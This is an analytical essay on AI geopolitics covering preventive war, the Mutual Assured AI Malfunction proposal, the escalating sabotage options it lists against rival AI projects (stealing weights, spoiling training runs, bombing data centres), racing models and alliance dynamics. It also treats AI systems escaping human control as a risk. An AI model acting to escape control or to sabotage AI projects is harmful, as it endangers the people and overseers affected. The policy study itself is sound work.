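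A slower decline need not lead to war. If the weaker side's chance fell only to 37 per cent in the next period, it could still count on 0.37 × 9 − 1 = 2.33 later, or 3.33 including the first period's income. A more expensive war is also less tempting: if fighting cost three periods' income, it would be worth only 1, no better than the deal. A state that is behind in AI therefore has most reason to attack if it expects a sudden and lasting loss of power and thinks a fairly cheap attack could prevent it.

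In this example, no state chooses the shift in power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), studied shifts that a state causes by choosing to arm. They find that there is no war if the state's rival can see the decision. The rival tolerates a small shift because it isn't worth fighting over, and the state doesn't attempt a large one because that would provoke an attack. War becomes possible when the rival can't see the decision clearly. The state may then try to arm in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. Some of these attacks hit states that were not arming, and their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

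AI fits this model imperfectly because companies develop it largely for profit, and a government might not give up a major source of economic growth as readily as it would give up a weapons programme. The threat of attack may therefore fail to stop the shift even when everyone can see it coming.

Writers on AI disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could tempt states into war. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". If so, warning governments about how powerful AI might become could itself make an attack more likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette among the writers who think preventive war least likely, and Dan Hendrycks,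 director of the Center for AI Safety, among those who think it most likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of attack can keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that nuclear powers threaten each other with. Under MAIM, states don't bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. The argument has five premises.

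1. A state that achieved dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can see the attempt coming.
3. They can disable the project.
4. Their threat to do so is credible.
5. The state they threaten therefore holds back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Rivals would be in danger either way, since a state that kept control of the resulting AI could dominate them, and a state that lost control might get everyone killed.

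The rivals could respond in steps, from spying to open war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
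| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that already exists because today's AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.

They also propose ways to keep this situation stable. Governments should tell one another in advance what they would respond to and how. They should develop better cyberweapons, so that they have alternatives to bombs, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves customers. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether the owner was following the rules. Governments could also build shared off-switches.

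The most unusual recommendation from Hendrycks and colleagues is that states should leave their data centres vulnerable. They want an understanding that nobody will fortify AI projects, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. They add that burying a large data centre would be a poor investment because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

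MAIM is meant to be temporary. Once AI has made the major powers richer and relations between them have improved, they could jointly supervise a slow recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and share the results.

### Fear and red lines

The first premise depends on a large gap between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one will open. They argue that China was only about six months behind at the time, and that model theft and nuclear deterrence also limit a leader's advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They add that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and that no government can base its security on the hope that those companies will fail.

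In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Many discoveries would also take years to test and manufacture, so there would be no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the rest. The bargaining example partly supports him, because a gradual decline leaves room for a deal at each step. But this is a forecast, and if automated research compressed a decade of progress into a year, the decline would look sudden to any government.

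Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Mazarr accepts this and reports that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to expect a sudden defeat. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be sure enough of the danger to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers don't need much persuading, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. That is a good reason to expect espionage and plans for sabotage, but a president will want stronger evidence before approving an air strike.

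MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which presents its author's views and not the institute's, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the point at which the threatened response begins. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and the two must be able to communicate clearly about it. The rival also needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state would gain from the action, and the state's leaders must take both into account.

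Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the red line. The MIRI essay objects that this leaves very little time to respond. A rival that needs two months to detect a recursion, one to decide and one to sabotage it can act in time if the recursion takes six months, but is far too late if it takes six weeks. A company could also approach the line gradually, with AI systems doing half of its research this year, 60 per cent next spring and 70 per cent by the summer. No single increase would look like a reason for war. Drawing the line earlier, at the development of dangerous abilities, would not solve the problem, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, or how far later improvements will take it.

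Inspections could make it easier to tell when the line has been crossed, but the plan for getting them is circular, according to the essay. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, yet a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. To avoid this problem, it might have to make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, which amounts to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how much damage would trigger this response, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts likewise enforce a duty to take "reasonable" care without defining it exactly. States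 could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks or minor acts of sabotage that serve as warnings.

Vague red lines work best when the forbidden act is hard to hide, so the comparison with cyberattacks is only partly helpful. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, even if they disagreed about how to respond, but a rival might not notice that a company had handed its research over to AI.

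The MIRI essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to act. But governments would then have to give up, or at least delay, many of the benefits of advanced AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM partly to avoid this.

### Whether sabotage works

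A project can recover from many kinds of sabotage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. An attack on AI chips might do no better, because owners could switch off the power before it spread. In war games the essay's author has played, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Wildeford and Delaney add that states can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

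Physical attacks would be hard to carry out at the scale needed. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. Mazarr restated the argument in 2026, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

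Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses that are harder to repair. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself against all this, but it would fall behind competitors that spent the same time and money on research.

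How much sabotage a state needs depends on its goal. A state that is four months behind can catch up by delaying the leader four months, if its own project keeps going. The critics tend to overlook that temporary damage might therefore be enough to preserve a balance of power. Stealing the leader's model could have the same effect without destroying anything. But the leader would probably retaliate against the follower's project, and if both slowed down equally, the follower would still be behind. A delay also does little for a state that fears losing control of AI, unless someone uses the extra time to make AI safer.

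### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace. The victim's weapons would survive the attack and would almost certainly reach their targets in retaliation. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI lacks several of these features and may lack the rest. For instance, training a large model is a normal commercial activity, whereas bombing a data centre is an act of war.

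Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD. MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states disable a dangerous project before it is finished, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. The target also doesn't have to know who sabotaged it, because the risk of sabotage discourages the project either way.

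This reply resolves several of the objections, but it also makes MAIM look less stable than MAD. A government that sees ambiguous signs of a recursion may lose its chance to act if it waits, whereas one that sees an ambiguous radar signal can wait because it will still be able to retaliate if the missiles are real. Rehman and colleagues warned that each side would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to do so.

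Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause wars, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. A state with a weak AI programme of its own, such as Russia, might consider preventive war even if MAIM had never been proposed. They think agreed steps and inspections would at least make an early or mistaken attack less likely. That is plausible if states adopt the whole proposal, but if they adopt only the threats, they will face the dangers that Rehman and colleagues describe with few of the safeguards.

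The threat also has to be believable. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would take a large risk by openly crippling an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. Until that happens, bombing could stop a great deal but is hard to threaten believably, which leaves covert sabotage, a believable threat that may not stop much.

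### Whether the target would stop

Rehman and colleagues object that even a state that believes the threat may go ahead, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. The formula for a secret bid in the section on detection shows how much this matters. If dominance is worth 100 and a sabotaged state loses only the 10 it has invested, the bid is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 91 per cent. If the rival would also inflict damage worth 90 on other targets, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

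The second case is deterrence by punishment, while a threat only to spoil the project is deterrence by denial. According to the MIRI essay, denial tends to be more stable, but sabotage that only delays a project is a weak form of denial. States would then have to threaten punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation. The essay allows that cautious leaders might give up a bid that looked good in theory if they thought it would probably fail. Leaders who feared that a rival was about to win might do the opposite.

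Threats of attack can also make a state hurry. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so it has a reason to finish quickly and in secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might switch to less dangerous methods if rivals concentrated their threats on automated research. If it fortified its project and rejected every request for inspection, its rivals would at least know what they were facing. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would persist against such a determined response. Barnett and Scher are less hopeful. They rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and under an American government project to dominate AI, though they think the risk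 of losing control of AI would be lower with sabotage.

### Resilience instead of vulnerability

In 2026 researchers at RAND proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks harder by hiding, dispersing and defending their data centres. Both countries would keep spying on each other and try not to fall far behind. He also recommends spending heavily to protect society against AI-assisted terrorism and AI systems that escape control, which he considers more pressing dangers than a sudden bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

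In the bargaining example, if better defences cut the weaker side's chance of winning from 40 to 20 per cent, fighting at once would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. That is the same as the peaceful deal, so the weaker side would have no reason to attack. But the defences would keep the peace by removing its last chance to stop the shift in power, leaving it at the leader's mercy from the second period on. Mazarr can accept this because he doesn't expect any state to gain that much power. Someone who does expect it will see a well-defended data centre as preparation for a bid for dominance.

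A rival that sees the leader starting to fortify its data centres may attack before the work is finished.

### Promising restraint

A leader could instead try to solve the commitment problem directly, by convincing rivals that it would not use its power to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust one another's assurances about superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this argument never considers whether a state could build such trust deliberately, and in *Demonstrating Restraint* they explore how the United States might do so. By restraint, they mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if it had AI that made this easy. It could still develop the AI and compete.

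They identify two obstacles. First, a country's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave if no one could resist it, and a penalty that seems large now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Second, intentions can change, because a new president may want different things and having great power may change people.

Many familiar ways of showing good faith fail for these reasons. Suppose domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader. After permanently giving up 20 to make a peaceful gesture, that leader could still attack and come out 80 ahead. Peaceful and aggressive leaders would both be willing to make the gesture, so a rival can't use it to tell them apart. A public promise is similarly weak if breaking it would do only 20 worth of damage to the leader's reputation. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains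 the aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a country that had become all-powerful, and its own voters might not want to.

They assess a long list of measures, the last three of which they call speculative.

| Measure | How it could reassure rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular contact gives evidence of American aims | Talk is cheap, and aims may change |
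| Appointing officials known for restraint | They would be less willing to attack | They may leave office or change their minds |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into AI systems' instructions | The systems would refuse to help with an attack | Training doesn't reliably produce such refusals, and owners can undo it |
| Chips that block certain AI abilities | The AI could not design the most threatening weapons | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
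| More power for Congress over the use of force | A president would find it harder to attack alone | A very quick or covert attack might escape the rules |
| Escrow | The United States would forfeit assets held abroad if it attacked | The assets may be worth too little, or it might seize them back |
| Active shields | Weapons would fire only in response to an attack | They would have to make up most of the arsenal and be hard to fool |
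| Automatic degradation | An attack would disable America's own key systems | Enemies might trigger it falsely, and new systems might lack it |

The effect of the proposal about Congress would depend on its details. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-directed attack, which could involve no service members and be over in a day.

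Escrow is more promising because it doesn't depend on voters or on the leader's conscience. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids one problem with a cash deposit, which the United States could wait to get back before attacking. Much as under MAIM, the leader's computers would be exposed to destruction, but here the leader would have agreed to the exposure. However, the United States would have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause, and Patell and Guest think the country is very unlikely to give up so much control today.

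Any limit on what AI systems can do faces the verification problem from the previous section. Rivals would also have to believe that those systems would not help build successors without the same limits.

For these reasons Patell and Guest doubt that any of the more practical measures could reassure a rival that was certain it was about to be destroyed. Real governments are less certain. In the model, a rival attacks if it thinks its chance of being destroyed is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from destruction. If war would be a fifth as bad as destruction, the threshold is 20 per cent. Suppose the rival sees a 60 per cent chance that dominance through AI is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will achieve it if it is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a chance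 of about 22 per cent, so the rival attacks. If modest reassurance lowers the last of the three chances to 50 per cent, the result falls to 18 per cent and the rival doesn't attack. The reassurance also might not have to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

The same measures could backfire by alarming a rival that was not already worried. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think the United States was close to having such weapons.

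Restraint also does not prevent accidents. A rival might fully trust American intentions and still fear that the United States would lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about a recursion for this reason. To reassure them, the United States would have to show that it could control the AI it was building, or delay building it.

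## How racing affects safety

A developer that holds a model back for safety tests gives its rivals time to overtake it. If every developer would rather take a risk than lose, each may cut its tests a little, see the others do the same, and cut them again. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out where this process ends.

### Trading safety for speed

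In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It uses five quantities.

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- **μ** is the highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more the race depends on skill and the less on taking risks.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
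- **e** is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

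Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower must choose a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The follower chooses s − Δ, which keeps it close enough to stop the leader from taking more precautions.

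For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.4, the follower's is 1.1, and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If it chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

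### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know less. If neither of two teams knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ / (2e). This can happen when a company knows its staff and budget but has no idea how hard the AI is to build. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e). In both cases, s cannot go above 1. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases, averaging over all possible capabilities.

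| Teams | μ | e | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams does too, except that it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and hostility (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

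Surprisingly, knowing how capable the teams are can make disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting its precautions. But it wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind, and two strong teams are often close. With two teams, μ at 10 and e at 1, public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from about 1 to 10 per cent. Knowledge can also help, as the fourth row of the table shows, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has no need to hurry.

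### Races decided partly by luck

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of winning is 65 per cent if m is 2 and 95 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model's.

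When luck matters more, two states that know they are evenly matched gain less by cutting safety, so public knowledge does less harm. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6, at which point a lead of 0.3 wins roughly 86 per cent of the time. They expect a race to be more decisive when researchers are improving an existing technology than when they are searching for something new. The older warning about public knowledge may therefore apply if better AI mostly requires more chips and data, but may not if success depends on an unpredictable breakthrough.

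Secrecy is dangerous because it can speed up a race, as the missile race of the 1950s shows. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing how many they had. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. It is less clear how much safety the Americans gave up by building quickly.

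Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both sides' tests are equally dangerous, a cautious state still suffers from its rival's carelessness, so it benefits less from being cautious. With maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, each state then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

A follower that is far behind may be dangerous too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states with risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use such a technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing work by Stafford and others, report that a larger gap increases the risk between very hostile rivals. Some experimental evidence supports the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026),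 participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. However, they were playing a game, and a government might be more careful with a real disaster at stake.

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to one another. In a longer race, seeing what a rival does can make restraint easier. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that decide when to stop advancing. If the danger is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. When neither can reliably tell whether the other has stopped, both may carry on, each hoping the other will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

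### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Racing to build superintelligence makes sense only if winning would bring an enormous advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an advantage that large would also make the race too dangerous to enter. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

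The leader in such a race would risk a preventive attack unless one of three conditions held. Its rival might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then the rival would not be racing and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader might keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely because of its size. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Good security would not remove the risk, because a rival that couldn't steal the leader's work would be more tempted to attack.

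The race is for a system that could defeat every army, and such a system would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead of all other AI, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the leader in the race avoided both war and loss of control, whoever ran the system could still use it to seize power at home.

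Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing is strongest about war, because a rival's fear grows with what it stands to lose. It is weaker about loss of control, because they take no position on how likely that is. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control can accept most of their reasoning and still want to race.

They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, building is safer. But if building also carried a 15 per cent risk of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of China building from 20 to 5 per cent would also make holding back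 safer.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what governments would prefer if they could trust their rival not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if its rival does. The table gives one state's payoffs in their examples.

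| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the rival in the trust dilemma holds back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 1/2. A trust dilemma can still end in a race if the dangers seem modest or the rival seems untrustworthy.

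*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at the prisoner's dilemma by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses. The paper leaves disaster out of the measure on the grounds that governments see defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a distant one. Some governments may think this way, but that doesn't show they are right. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a different two-country game that includes safety to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

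*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts being overtaken first among three risks. At most one side can win a race, and a country that provokes one may lose it.

The second risk is war. A race would encourage states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may each believe they are stronger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would readily attack the other's AI projects, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The same attitude makes leaders less likely to take seriously the third risk, that humanity loses control of AI.

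A race would leave less time for alignment research, take people and money away from it, and make rivals less willing to share what they learn. With several developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more.

### The case for racing

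Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring dominance. He argues that China could still build it first and that the survival of the free world is at stake. American officials have expressed similar fears. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

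Aschenbrenner also claims that racing could make AI safer. A country with a large lead could use part of it to work on alignment when the most dangerous work began. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this claim. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead faces a 40 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 70 per cent for one that is 0.3 ahead. The case for racing is stronger if the rival takes no precautions. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can then win with a safety level just under 0.4, whereas disaster is certain if the leader drops out.

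But each team's capability is fixed in that model. In a real race, the rival may respond to the leader's efforts by trying harder, in which case both sides move faster but the lead does not grow. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack before the United States wins and the American government wants to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so. Companies have not always kept their promises on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20 per cent of its computing power to its superintelligence alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

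Supporters of racing can also argue that researchers need very capable models to learn how to align them. Researchers can study those models directly and may be able to use them to help with the research. This is a good reason to want access to advanced AI, but a slower race would give researchers more time with each model.

### Is China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, so the case for racing depends heavily on whether China is doing so. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated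 actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation.

The American government has not always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, although it tightened other restrictions in November 2026.

China's public behaviour can't rule out a secret AI programme. Its smaller share of computing power reveals little about its intentions, since a shortage of chips may be the main thing holding it back. Chinese companies could also race without a government plan, as American ones do. China's policy may change too. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is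 racing.

The evidence so far shows strong competition in AI but no Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence. Governments have overestimated a rival's programme before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but Germany never came close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

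## How rivals combine

A country or company that expects to lose a race can join forces with others. Suppose three powers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's military and economic strength. They could combine in four ways.

| Combination | Example | Effect on the number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance against the strongest | The 30 and the 20 join forces | Two evenly matched sides, so nobody dominates |
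| Siding with the strongest | The 20 joins the 50 | 70 against 30, so the world moves towards a unipolar outcome |
| Agreement among equals | All three accept the same rules, and none commands the others | Three poles remain as long as each could still leave |
| Full merger | The 30 and the 20 become one state | Two poles, or one if all three merge |

Rivals can leave an alliance much more easily than they can undo a merger. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together in 1945, and within about two years the first two were in a cold war with the third. Texas was an independent republic until it joined the United States in 1845. It tried to leave in 1861, but its side lost the civil war that followed.

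An agreement among equals can come close to a merger. The extreme case is the binding world treaty described earlier, which creates a singleton without a ruler.

### Joining the weaker or the stronger side

Political scientists call an alliance against the strongest power "balancing" and siding with that power "bandwagoning". Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states that are free to choose usually join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, weapons and apparent intentions as well as strength. This helps explain why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 rather than against it.

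Balancing can fail. In the third century BCE, six Chinese states formed several alliances against the growing state of Qin. Qin broke these up by offering members separate deals, and it conquered all six states between 230 and 221 BCE.

Suppose a middle power is deciding whether to join an alliance against the leader in AI. It values full independence at 10, a place under the leader's protection at 6, and defeat at 0. If the alliance succeeds only when the others join too, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that they will is above 60 per cent. If the leader has grown so strong that even the full alliance would succeed only half the time, joining is worth at most 5, and the middle power does better to side with the leader whatever the others do. Such an alliance would therefore have to form early, possibly before its members were sure they needed it.

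Siding with the leader is also risky, because the leader may break its promises once it no longer needs help. If this risk leads the middle power to value the leader's protection at only 2, it should join even the weaker alliance when the others are more than 40 per cent likely to join.

### When a small party keeps its influence

Suppose three parties have 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the power, and a majority decides. Any two of them make a majority, so the smallest is as useful in a coalition as either of the others. If the shares are 60, 30 and 10, the largest party wins alone and the smallest can't affect the outcome, although its share hasn't changed. In general, the smallest of three parties can affect the outcome only if its share is larger than the gap between the other two.

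Even a party with a vote may have no influence. From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community had 17 votes when they decided by weighted majority, and needed 12 to pass a proposal. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Any combination of the other countries' votes added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never raise the total from 11 to the required 12.

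A small party that can tip the balance between two large ones still isn't safe, because the large ones can share everything between themselves. If they agree on half each, the small party can offer one of them 60 per cent and keep 40. The excluded large party can then offer the small one 50 per cent. Whatever the division, some party can make a better offer. A binding deal between the two large parties would end the bidding, so smaller parties have good reason to fear one.

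*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that competition between the United States and China for markets gives India leverage. India has little leverage in AI computing, because the United States is so far ahead of China in Segal's figures that the case resembles the example in which the largest party wins alone. It may have more where the two countries are more evenly matched, for instance as a source of customers or of support in international bodies. A small country can also have influence if it supplies something nobody else can, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-making machines. That influence lasts only until a rival learns to build them.

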